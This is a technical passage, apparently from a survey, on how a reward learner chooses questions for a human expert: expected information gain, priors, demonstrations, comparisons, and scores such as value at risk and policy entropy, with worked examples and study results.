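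Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for questions, which tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a question that scores better than its neighbours, before it reaches the useless question with the highest score. These local optima can be informative. This is still a weakness of the method, because a better search would produce worse questions.

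### Simulated users and the "About Equal" option

To measure how much this slows learning, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated environments. One was an abstract linear system with a six-dimensional state. In the others, a car shared a road with another vehicle, a robot tossed an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot's arm reached for a target among obstacles. For each environment they drew 100 sets of reward weights at random and simulated a Boltzmann-rational user for each set. They measured progress by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learner's sampled weights. Alignment is 1 when all the samples point in the same direction as the true weights. It rose faster with EIG in every environment.

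They also tested a version in which users could answer "About Equal". This model has a parameter δ, the smallest difference a user can notice:

$$P(\xi_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+R(\xi_2)-R(\xi_1)}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\xi_1)\,P(\xi_2)$$

With δ = 0, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With δ = 1, the setting used in the experiments, a user says "About Equal" 46% of the time when the options are worth the same and 10% of the time when their worth differs by 3.

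The table shows how many wrong answers the simulated users gave on average, where a wrong answer means picking the trajectory with the lower reward.

| Environment | EIG, forced choice | Volume removal, forced choice | EIG, "About Equal" allowed | Volume removal, "About Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
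| Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Under forced choice, EIG led to roughly a third to a half fewer wrong answers than volume removal, with the greatest difference among the early questions. Users who could answer "About Equal" did so 6.3 to 9.1 times on average with EIG and 10.7 to 11.4 times with volume removal. But Bıyık and colleagues note that EIG led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so most of the difference in the table comes from volume removal selecting hard questions rather than from EIG selecting unusually easy ones.

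Allowing "About Equal" sped up learning with both scores, partly because users no longer had to guess and partly because the answer is itself evidence for candidate rewards under which the two trajectories have similar returns. When Bıyık and colleagues had the learner discard these answers, it learned more slowly in three of the environments and almost as fast in the linear system. When users' δ varied between 0 and 2 and was unknown to the learner, learning was slower than with a known δ but still faster than with forced choices.

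The extra option only partly fixes volume removal. With δ = 1, a pair of identical trajectories scores 0.64, a little below the maximum of 0.67 for three possible answers, so it is no longer the best question. But at δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, users shown identical trajectories would give each of the three answers a third of the time. The useless question would then reach the maximum again, although its EIG is zero at any δ.

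All of these simulations favour EIG in one respect, because the simulated users followed the same model of choice that the learner used to score its questions. The learner's estimates of the users' uncertainty were therefore correct. The simulations do not test whether real people find the questions easier.

### People answering a robot's questions

Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a reaching task with a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the task features, described in plain language, to encourage them to be consistent. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by EIG and 15 by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question. They had to pick one of two trajectories each time. After every question they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they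 could tell the options apart.

Participants found the EIG questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not distinguish. The difference was statistically significant in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005), but not on the physical robot.

At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched two trajectories, one optimised for the reward learned with each method, and tended to say that the EIG trajectory fitted their preferences better (p < 0.05). The researchers left this step out for the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation. The study is good evidence that EIG produces better questions than volume removal. It did not test random questions, so it does not show how much better EIG is than choosing questions at random.

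In the second term of the EIG, how easy a question is depends only on the gap in reward between the options. Two trajectories might differ greatly in value and still be hard to compare, for example if one is much faster and the other much safer. Bıyık et al. (2021) also point to later research in which easy questions misled people into thinking that the robot had not understood what it had learned.

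### Scores that look for costly mistakes

With some other scores, the learner chooses candidate rewards first and then plans trajectories from them. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) describe two such scores in *APReL*, a software library for learning from comparisons. The disagreement score, which Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer proposed, favours pairs of candidate rewards that are both probable and very different. The learner plans the best trajectory for each reward and asks the expert to compare the two. Since the trajectories are optimised for different rewards, they are less likely to look alike.

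The maximum-regret score, from Wilde, Kulić and Smith, is high for a pair of candidate rewards when the best trajectory under each does badly under the other. On the mud grid, the short path loses 2.29 if mud is penalized and the detour loses 1.71 if mud is harmless, so the learner would ask the expert to compare these two routes.

Regret and EIG can score the same question differently, because EIG also counts information about the reward that wouldn't help the learner act better. Suppose the learner already knew that the mud's weight was either −4 or −40. The detour is the best route in both cases, so the answer can't reduce regret and the regret score is zero. Asking the expert to compare the two routes would still yield about 0.05 bits of information, because an expert with a weight of −4 would occasionally choose the mud.

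### Choosing from a menu of reward functions

The derivation of the EIG holds for any kind of answer the expert might give, as long as we know the probability of each answer under each candidate reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the EIG to learn from a designer who chooses between reward functions instead of trajectories.

People who build AI agents often write a reward function, watch what the agent does and revise the reward until the behaviour looks right. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is building an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function penalizes only price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job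 done. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picked one in her tests. Given a new set of flights, it buys a cheap overnight one.

An earlier method called inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats Alice's final reward function as evidence about what she wants and not as a literal statement of it. It assumes that she is likelier to write a reward function w if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward R:

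$$P(w\mid R)\propto \exp\big(\beta\times\text{expected return, under } R, \text{ of the behaviour } w \text{ produces}\big)$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with reward functions as the options. It keeps the learner from assuming that Alice left the penalty out on purpose, but the learner still can't infer what the penalty should be, because Alice's reward function shows only that the nonstop flight was the best one available in training.

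In active inverse reward design, Alice instead chooses from a short menu of reward functions. Suppose the learner already knows that she dislikes layovers. It offers two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight Alice wants most. She picks the second reward function, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth the extra $2 to her. The learner scores each possible menu by its EIG, with the same two terms as before.

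Asking Alice to choose from short menus of reward functions can reveal more than letting her choose from the full list. If she never erred and the list had 100 reward functions, picking the best one would have 100 possible outcomes and give at most 6.6 bits, however often she repeated it. Choices from short menus could eventually reveal how she ranks the whole list. There are 100! possible rankings, so this could give up to 525 bits, although the real figure would be lower because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

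Mindermann and colleagues studied two kinds of menu. A discrete menu is a small set of complete reward functions. With 100 reward functions there are about 75 million possible menus of five, so the learner builds a menu by repeatedly adding the reward function that raises the EIG most. In a feature query, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the learner fixes the others at informative values. This may be easier to answer, because two reward functions that differ in many ways at once can be hard to compare. The designer could, for example, move a slider and watch the agent's behaviour change.

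They tested both kinds with simulated designers in two settings. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 hot or cold objects, looking for warmth. In most experiments, the learner started with a million equally likely candidate rewards. It asked 20 questions, and after each answer they measured the regret of an agent that planned with the posterior average reward in 100 new environments.

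In a smaller test with 10,000 candidate rewards, small menus chosen at random led to lower regret after as few as five questions than having the designer choose repeatedly from the full list. Larger menus did better at the start, when the learner still had to find out what the designer liked best. Choosing menus by EIG reduced regret substantially further, and its advantage over random menus grew with time, probably because a random menu is unlikely to address the little that remains uncertain. Building menus one reward function at a time worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random menus and took much less computation. For feature queries, the best results came from choosing both which weight to ask about and what values to give the others, but choosing only the weight did nearly as well.

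These results come from simulated designers, who made errors at exactly the rate the learner assumed and chose as well from large menus as from small ones. Mindermann and colleagues call the assumption about menu size unrealistic, and they did not test the method on people. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, whichever menus it chooses.

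In another experiment, the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, while the menus contained only simple linear reward functions. A learner that considered rewards with such interactions could still infer the true one, because it learned from the behaviour each option would produce and not from the option's formula. A learner that considered only linear rewards became confident in a wrong answer, as its entropy fell to a low level while its regret in new environments stayed high. EIG measures progress only among the candidates the learner considers, and MacKay warned in 1992 that this dependence on a correct set of hypotheses might be the main weakness of such criteria.

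## How the prior changes which question is most informative

The EIG of a question is an average over the candidate rewards, weighted by their current probabilities, so it can't be computed without a prior. The best question for one learner can be useless to another that has the same candidates and the same model of the expert but assigns the candidates different probabilities.

Suppose there are four candidate rewards, R₁ to R₄, and an expert who never errs. Question X has one answer if R₁ is true and another if any of the rest is. Question Y separates R₁ and R₂ from R₃ and R₄. The expert has no uncertainty when answering, so the EIG is simply the entropy of the answer. If the first answer has probability p, this is

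$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Prior on R₁, R₂, R₃, R₄ | Chance of first answer to X | EIG of X | Chance of first answer to Y | EIG of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25% | 0.81 bits | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 50% | 1 bit | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0% | 0 bits | 50% | 1 bit |

With the uniform prior, the learner should ask Y, which splits the probability in half. With the second prior, it is already 80% sure of the answer to Y and should ask X. In each of the last two rows, it already knows the answer to one of the questions.

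### Open questions and nearly settled ones

Suppose there are two candidate rewards and an expert who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The expert's errors contribute h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the candidates are equally likely, so are the two answers, and the expected information gain (EIG) is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the learner is 90% sure of the first candidate, the answer matching that candidate has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the EIG falls to h(0.82) − 0.47 = 0.21 bits.

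The expected answer would raise the learner's confidence only from 90% to 98.8%. The unexpected answer, which has an 18% chance of occurring, would lower it to 50%.

An unreliable answer to an open question can therefore be more informative than a perfect answer to a nearly settled one. When the learner's prior is 90–10, an infallible expert can provide only 0.47 bits on average, less than the 0.53 bits that the fallible expert provides at even odds.

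The falling value also suggests when to stop. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, subtract a cost from each question's EIG and end the session when no question's EIG exceeds its cost. They prove that this is optimal, but their proof treats all later questions as fixed in advance. If the second question can instead be chosen using the first answer, two questions can together provide more information than they cost, even when neither does alone.

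### A Gaussian prior

Most rewards have weights that can take any value, so the candidates form a continuum. The simplest case to work out is a linear reward with a Gaussian prior. The weights w have covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal holds the variance of each weight and whose other entries describe how the weights vary together. The learner shows the expert a trajectory with feature totals x, and the expert rates it with a number:

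$$y = x^\top w + \varepsilon$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The learner's uncertainty about the rating comes from both the weights and the noise, so y has variance xᵀΣx + σ². The expert's own uncertainty comes from the noise alone. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ log₂(2πev), and subtracting one entropy from the other gives

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{x^\top\Sigma x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

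The most informative question is the one whose answer has the largest prior variance relative to the noise. Suppose the prior variance is 9 for mud's weight and 1 for gravel's, and ratings have noise variance 1. Rating one muddy square provides 1.66 bits, and rating one gravel square provides 0.5. If the expert rated mud less consistently, with noise variance 9, both ratings would provide 0.5 bits.

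The prior mean doesn't appear in the formula, so what matters is how sure the learner is about mud, not how bad it expects mud to be. The replies don't affect the posterior variance either, so this learner could choose all its questions before hearing any answers. The prior mean does matter for comparisons, where the expert can give only two replies. If the learner already expects one trajectory to be much better, it can predict the reply and would learn little by asking.

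### What one answer teaches about other features

Off-diagonal entries in Σ let the learner draw conclusions about features it never asked about. Suppose the weights of mud and puddles each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because people who dislike one usually dislike the other. The expert rates a muddy square, with noise variance 1. The variance of the mud's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, and that of the puddles' weight falls to

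$$1-\frac{0.8^2}{1+1}=0.68$$

With independent weights, the second variance would have stayed at 1.

The correlation also changes which question is best. The table gives the EIG of three ratings, all with noise variance 1.

| What the expert rates | Independent weights | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One muddy square | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| A route through one muddy square and one puddle | 0.79 bits | 1.10 bits |
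| How much better mud is than a puddle | 0.79 bits | 0.24 bits |

A learner that expects mud and puddles to be about equally bad learns little by asking which is worse. It learns more by asking about a route that includes both, because the answer shows how much the expert minds wet ground in general.

### The priors that researchers use

For someone with no information about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between a lowest and a highest value. Such a prior still implies how likely each behaviour is to be best, and this depends on the limits. On the mud grid, with the goal's weight at 10, the detour is the better route if the mud's weight is below −1.71. A uniform prior from −2 to 0 gives this a probability of 15%, and one from −10 to 0 gives it 83%. Asking an infallible expert for a move at the start would give an expected 0.60 bits of information under the first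 prior and 0.66 under the second. If the range ran from −100 to 0, the learner would be 98% sure of the detour, and the question would give only 0.12 bits. The learner would do better to ask in a setting where the detour lost about 50 in reward.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses that widest range for a 6 × 6 grid where all squares of a terrain type share one reward and only the rewards of mud, water and lava are unknown. It also tests a 7 × 7 grid where each square's reward is drawn independently. On the first grid, the EIG was concentrated in a few starting squares, and a single action from one of them was nearly as informative as a whole trajectory. On the second, whole trajectories were considerably more informative than single actions.

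Active selection can still have an advantage when rewards are independent. Bajgar and colleagues found that choosing by expected information gain beat random sampling on both of their grids. In the early experiments of Lopes and colleagues, which used a different score, independent rewards seemed to remove the advantage.

Often only a few things matter to the expert. For problems where most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero. For problems with a goal, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards. The Beta distribution in their paper is symmetric, so it makes rewards near the top as likely as rewards near the bottom, although one would expect only a few states to be goals.

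A sparse prior favours questions that change many features at once. Suppose each feature independently has a 10% chance of mattering to the expert, who always answers correctly. Asking about one feature yields 0.47 bits, the binary entropy h(0.1). If the learner instead changes seven features together and asks whether the expert minds, the chance that none of them matters is 0.9⁷ = 48%, so the answer yields almost 1 bit, provided the features' effects don't cancel out. If each feature had a 50% chance of mattering, the single-feature question would yield 1 bit and the combined question only 0.07.

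A prior can also encode simplicity by assuming that the expert pursues a series of sub-goals. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method that divides the behaviour into parts and explains each part with its own simple reward. The method's prior covers all possible divisions, so nobody has to specify the number of sub-goals.

Other priors give more probability to reward functions in which similar states have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir tested one such prior, based on the Ising model from physics, on adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. Each state is a list of facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. The Ising prior makes the rewards of neighbouring states depend on each other. The learner recovered the rewards significantly better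 with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one, though it hadn't chosen the data it learned from.

A Gaussian process does the same for continuous features. It is a prior over functions under which the rewards of any set of trajectories are jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that shrinks as their features move apart. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) applied it to a robot that plays a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the user. The Gaussian process can express every ranking of the targets using only the speed and angle of the shot, while a linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target.

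A comparison gives information only about the difference between two trajectories' rewards, so the learner should choose comparisons based on the prior variance of that difference. If the two rewards each have prior variance 1 and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ). For two nearly identical trajectories, ρ is close to 1, so their rewards are almost certain to be about the same and comparing them would give almost no information. An answer about one trajectory also gives information about similar ones, so the learner's next question tends to involve trajectories unlike those it has already asked about.

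A restrictive prior may exclude the true reward. In simulations of a robot that adapts to its user, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that active questions could identify the reward precisely only if the reward model was flexible enough. The paper suggests that a Gaussian process may suit real people better.

Even methods without a stated prior usually have an implicit one. Choi and Kim (2011) showed that most earlier algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning amount to picking the most probable reward under some prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already identified the prior in Ng and Russell's algorithm as Laplacian.

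### When the expert's reliability is also unknown

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a joint prior on the reward and the expert's policy. In their experiments, each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rationality coefficient β has a gamma distribution with mean 1. The reward and β determine the policy through the Boltzmann rule. Apprentices trained on the inferred rewards consistently outperformed the expert. These tests were favourable to the method because the true rewards came from the same family of distributions as the prior.

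A joint prior can make a seemingly useless question worth asking. Suppose the learner on the mud grid gives even odds to harmless and penalized mud, and also to β = 0.1 and β = 5. At first, it would still learn nothing about the mud by asking for a move at the bottom right square. Then the expert steps down from the start, which raises the probability of penalized mud to 77%. That step is stronger evidence if the expert is reliable, which the learner can test by asking about the bottom right square. If the expert goes straight up to the goal, they are probably reliable, and the probability of penalized mud rises to 84%. If they go left, they are almost certainly unreliable, and it falls to 55%. The expected information gain about the mud from this question is now about 0.05 bits.

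*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), a follow-up by the same two researchers, replaced the uniform rewards with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states add up to 1. This fixes the scale of the reward, so the learner can no longer confuse a larger reward with a more reliable expert. It also means that when the learner finds a high reward in one state, less is left for the others.

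### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

A learner can also build its prior from data that it didn't choose. In the method of Bıyık and colleagues, the user first gives one or more demonstrations and then answers comparisons chosen by the learner. Starting from a uniform prior P(w), the demonstrations give

$$P(w\mid\text{demonstrations})\propto P(w)\prod_{\xi}\exp\big(\beta_D\,w^\top\Phi(\xi)\big)$$

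where Φ(ξ) holds the feature totals of demonstration ξ. They usually set β_D to 0.02, far below the value of 1 that they use for comparisons, so a demonstration only tilts the prior.

Like Ramachandran and Amir's, this formula leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, so a demonstration that goes round the mud would again give the learner no evidence that the expert was avoiding it. The problem is less severe in their own tasks, where the features are quantities such as speeds and distances that are rarely zero.

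They argue for putting demonstrations first. A fixed set of data carries the same total information in any order, so the learner gains nothing by delaying the demonstrations. If they come first, the learner can use them to choose its questions. For the four candidates from the beginning of this section, suppose a demonstration would move the learner from the uniform prior to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). After seeing it, the learner would ask X and gain 1 bit. If it had to ask before the demonstration, it would choose Y, whose answer would add only 0.72 bits to what the demonstration shows.

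Bıyık and colleagues state this as a theorem for any number of questions. The argument is sound for a single question and for a learner that plans its whole sequence optimally. But their learner picks the best next question each time, which can produce a worse sequence overall. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that choosing questions by information gain in this way has no guarantee.

In one experiment, simulated users in four environments each answered 15 comparisons and gave one demonstration, the best available trajectory under their true reward. Putting the demonstration first gave consistently better estimates of the reward than putting it later, but the differences were small. Leaving it out worsened the estimates much more, especially during the early questions.

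Another experiment measured how many comparisons a demonstration replaces, this time with the comparisons chosen by volume removal. The table shows how many comparisons a learner needed to match one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons.

| Environment | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 35 |
| Fetch arm | 20 |

These figures are rough. The experiment had only eight runs per setting, and two of the figures in the table exceed 25, the number of comparisons per run described in the paper.

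More demonstrations did not always help. Three demonstrations were better than one for the lunar lander. For driving, they were better only during the first 10 comparisons. On the Fetch arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the prior in the wrong place.

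In a study with a physical Fetch robot, 15 people trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better after the training with comparisons, and they preferred that method (p < 0.05 for both). They did not find it easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. When trained only on demonstrations, the robot sometimes made no attempt to reach its target because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. No group gave only comparisons, so the study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but provides little evidence about the value of the demonstration.

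*Asking Smarter Questions* proposes a way to correct priors built on poor demonstrations. People teaching a robot tend to neglect some features while they attend to others. The method detects the neglected features from the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task. It then fits a Gaussian to the posterior from the demonstrations and adjusts that Gaussian feature by feature. The weights of well-taught features keep their estimates, those of neglected features get a flat prior, and those of irrelevant features get a narrow prior around zero. Nearly all the remaining variance is then in the weights of the neglected features, so a learner that chooses questions by EIG asks about those features.

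In simulations with a robot arm, this prior led to 13.0% more reward than the unedited one after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. Fitting the Gaussian without editing it did worse than the usual method, so the gain came from the edits. Narrowing only the irrelevant weights gave part of the benefit. When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a good estimate and had to use questions to recover it.

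In a study with 12 people, the edited prior also significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling participants which feature to focus on. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the detection step.

### How long the prior matters

If the expert's answers distinguish between the candidates, the prior matters less as answers accumulate. Each answer multiplies the odds between two candidates by a likelihood ratio. With a 10% error rate, the ratio is 9 to 1 and favours the true candidate nine times out of ten, so an answer adds an average of 2.5 bits to that candidate's base-2 log odds. A prior of 99 to 1 against the true candidate is a deficit of 6.6 bits, which takes about three answers to overcome. If the expert errs 40% of the time, an answer adds an average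 of only 0.12 bits, and the same prior takes about 57 answers to overcome.

In the Gaussian case, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the average rating. If the prior has variance v, then after n ratings of the same feature the prior mean has weight

$$\frac{1}{1+nv/\sigma^2}$$

Nine ratings reduce this weight to 10% when v = σ², but only to 92% when v = σ²/100. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) notes that in the limit, as the prior variance goes to zero, the learner ignores the expert's data completely.

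Active selection can prolong the influence of a bad prior because, unlike random sampling, it is biased against questions about anything the prior treats as nearly settled. If the prior favors the wrong reward function over the right one by 99 to 1, a question that distinguishes them with a 10% error rate has an expected information gain of only 0.02 bits. The learner will prefer almost any question about something the prior leaves uncertain, even though three answers to this one would probably correct the mistake.

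Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, address this problem for experiments in general. They train a neural network to choose experiments and let the user supply a prior for each unknown quantity. A filter discards any prior that conflicts with the results so far. In four benchmarks, reliable priors sped up learning mainly in the early rounds, and when the priors were misleading, the network did about as well as it did without a supplied prior.

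Some effects of the prior are permanent. A candidate with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the expert does, and two candidates that predict the same answers to every available question keep their original odds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) illustrates this for continuous rewards, using a Gaussian prior over the rewards of the states. The behaviour of an infallible expert rules out the rewards that don't fit it, and the posterior over the remaining rewards is proportional to the prior.

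On the mud grid, an infallible expert who takes the detour shows only that the mud's weight is below −1.71. Given that, the average weight is −2.1 under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and −9.1 if the standard deviation is 10. More demonstrations on that grid would not bring learners with these two priors closer together. On a new grid where going round the mud lowered the reward by 5, the learner with the narrower prior would walk through the mud and the other would go round.

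## Choosing the situations in which to ask for a demonstration

Whereas a learner that asks for a comparison chooses both options, one that asks for a demonstration chooses only the state where the expert starts. The expert then demonstrates either a single action or a whole trajectory. In a single known environment, such as the mud grid, choosing a query means choosing a starting state, so the learner needs a score that ranks the states.

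If the aim is a good apprentice policy, the ideal score for a state is the regret the apprentice could expect to have left after the expert's reply there. The learner would query the state with the lowest score. On the mud grid at even odds, asking for one action at the start square lowers the expected regret from 0.86 to an average of 0.24, while asking at the bottom right square leaves it at 0.86.

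On larger problems, this score takes too much computation, because the learner would have to update its posterior, plan a new apprentice policy and evaluate it for every state, candidate reward and possible reply. Cohn, Durfee and Singh proposed a score close to this ideal in 2011, but Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it impractical for robots that learn in real time. The substitute scores below need less computation, but most of them can lead the learner to ask for a demonstration in the wrong state.

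### Policy entropy

The score that Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2009 measures how uncertain the learner is about the expert's policy in a state. Let $\Pi_s$ be the list of probabilities with which the expert picks each action in state s. These depend on the unknown reward, so the learner has a distribution over them, and the score is its entropy given the data D so far:

$$\text{score}(s)=H(\Pi_s\mid D)$$

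A state can score highly even if the learner already knows what to do there. Bajgar and colleagues show this with two states, each with two actions, and an expert with β = 2. In the "settled" state, the first action is certainly better, but the learner doesn't know by how much. In the "open" state, either action could be better.

| | Settled state | Open state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the first action | 5 or 7, equally likely | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) |
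| Reward of the second action | 1 | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) |
| Policy entropy | 1.0 bit | 0.86 bits |
| Information about the reward from one reply | 0.00015 bits | 0.085 bits |
| Apprentice's expected regret before the reply | 0 | 0.09 |
| Apprentice's expected regret after the reply | 0 | 0.02 |

In the settled state, the expert has two equally likely policies, one for each reward, so the entropy is 1 bit. In the open state, the actions are tied with probability 82% and each is better with probability 9%, so the entropy is 0.86 bits. The learner therefore queries the settled state, even though no reply there could change the apprentice's behaviour.

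The learner would also learn almost nothing about the reward from the reply. The expert picks the better action 99.97% of the time if that action's reward is 5 and 99.999% of the time if it is 7. The learner would need thousands of replies to tell the two rewards apart. Policy entropy measures the learner's uncertainty about the expert's probabilities, but a single reply is only one draw from them.

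However, the printed numbers don't support the objection when the score is computed as Lopes and colleagues compute it. They sort each probability into one of several equal ranges before taking the entropy, and Bajgar and colleagues use ten ranges in their experiments. Both of the settled state's probabilities fall in the top range, so its entropy would be zero and the learner would correctly query the open state. The objection does hold with other numbers. If the first action were better by either 0.5 or 1.5, the expert would pick it 73% or 95% of the time. These probabilities fall in different ranges, so the settled state would again score 1 bit.

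### The value at risk

Brown and colleagues score a state by how badly the apprentice might do from there. Their apprentice follows the policy π that is optimal for the most probable candidate reward. Its regret from state s depends on the true reward, so the learner has a distribution over it. The value at risk is a high quantile of this distribution:

$$\text{score}(s)=\text{VaR}_{\alpha}\big(V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi}_R(s)\,\big|\,D\big)$$

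Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best achievable return from s under reward R, $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is the apprentice's return, and α is usually 0.95. To estimate the score, the learner samples rewards from its posterior, computes the apprentice's regret under each, and takes the 95th percentile.

On the mud grid, suppose the expert has stepped down from the start once, which leaves a 14% chance that the mud is harmless. If it is, the apprentice's detour loses 1.71. Since 14% is more than 5%, the value at risk is 1.71 at the start and zero at every other square, so the learner asks at the start again. If the expert steps down a second time, the chance of harmless mud falls to 3%, and the value at risk at the start also falls to zero.

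The learner can therefore also use the score to decide when to stop asking, which it does once no state's value at risk exceeds a threshold. Brown and colleagues suggest expressing regret as a share of the best achievable return, so that someone can ask for a policy within, say, 5% of the best. Policy entropy has no comparable stopping point, because its value in bits does not measure how badly the apprentice might perform.

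In simulated 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, choosing queries by value at risk reduced the apprentice's loss faster than choosing them by policy entropy or at random. In a grid with barriers and sparse rewards, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked for a demonstration in the riskiest one. This led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements.

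Value at risk can still select the wrong state, because the regret from one state may come from a later choice. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two forks in a row. At the first, one action earns +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second fork. There, one action earns +10 and the other −10, and both end the process. The learner knows these amounts but not which action earns which, so the apprentice has to guess.

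From the second fork, the apprentice's regret is 0 or 20. From the first, it is 0, 4, 20γ or 4 + 20γ, each with probability 25%. The 90% value at risk is therefore 20 at the second fork and 4 + 20γ at the first, so the learner queries the first fork if γ is above 0.8. The paper instead gives 10 and 2 + 10γ, which are the expected regrets, but the threshold is the same.

That query does little good. Suppose the apprentice starts equally often at either fork. Its expected regret is

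$$\tfrac12(2+10\gamma)+\tfrac12\times 10=6+5\gamma$$

and not the printed 6 + 10γ. A reliable reply at the first fork lowers it only to 5 + 5γ, while one at the second lowers it to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first reply reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5 and the second from 10.5 to 1. Despite this example, Bajgar and colleagues consider value at risk a strong option, and their experiments support them.

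### Whole trajectories and the jail

A driver would rather drive for a few minutes in a simulator than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. Kweon, Hwang and Park therefore proposed a score for whole trajectories in 2023. The learner predicts the expert's next action in each state by averaging over its posterior, and takes the entropy of that prediction. The score of a starting state $s_0$ is the total entropy along the trajectory τ that the learner expects from there:

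$$\text{score}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau}H(a\mid s_t,D)\Big]$$

This is action entropy. Like volume removal, it doesn't subtract the expert's own uncertainty, so it is high wherever the expert chooses at random.

In the 6 × 6 grid of mud, water and lava that Bajgar and colleagues use, the bottom left square is a "jail" that the agent can enter but never leave. All five actions there (the four moves and staying put) have the same effect, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks each 20% of the time. The entropy of its choice is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five actions. Every further step in the jail adds the same amount, so no other starting square can score higher.

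The learner therefore asks for a demonstration that starts in the jail. This demonstration can't change the learner's posterior, so the jail keeps the highest score and the learner makes the same request forever. The same thing happens to a learner that asks for single actions in any environment with a terminal state, if it may query terminal states, because actions there have no effect.

Whether to ask for a whole trajectory or a single action depends mostly on how much effort each takes the expert. In their 2024 workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared the two, choosing both kinds of query by expected information gain (EIG). One trajectory helped the learner more than one action did. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner did better with as many single actions as the trajectory had steps, because it could choose each state based on the earlier replies.

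### Marking a trajectory instead of producing one

The expert can also judge a trajectory that the learner produces, as in Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, where the expert divides the trajectory into good and bad segments. This suits people who can recognise good behaviour but can't operate the robot. The learner samples rewards from its posterior, plans a trajectory for each, and shows the one whose expected labels would shift the posterior most.

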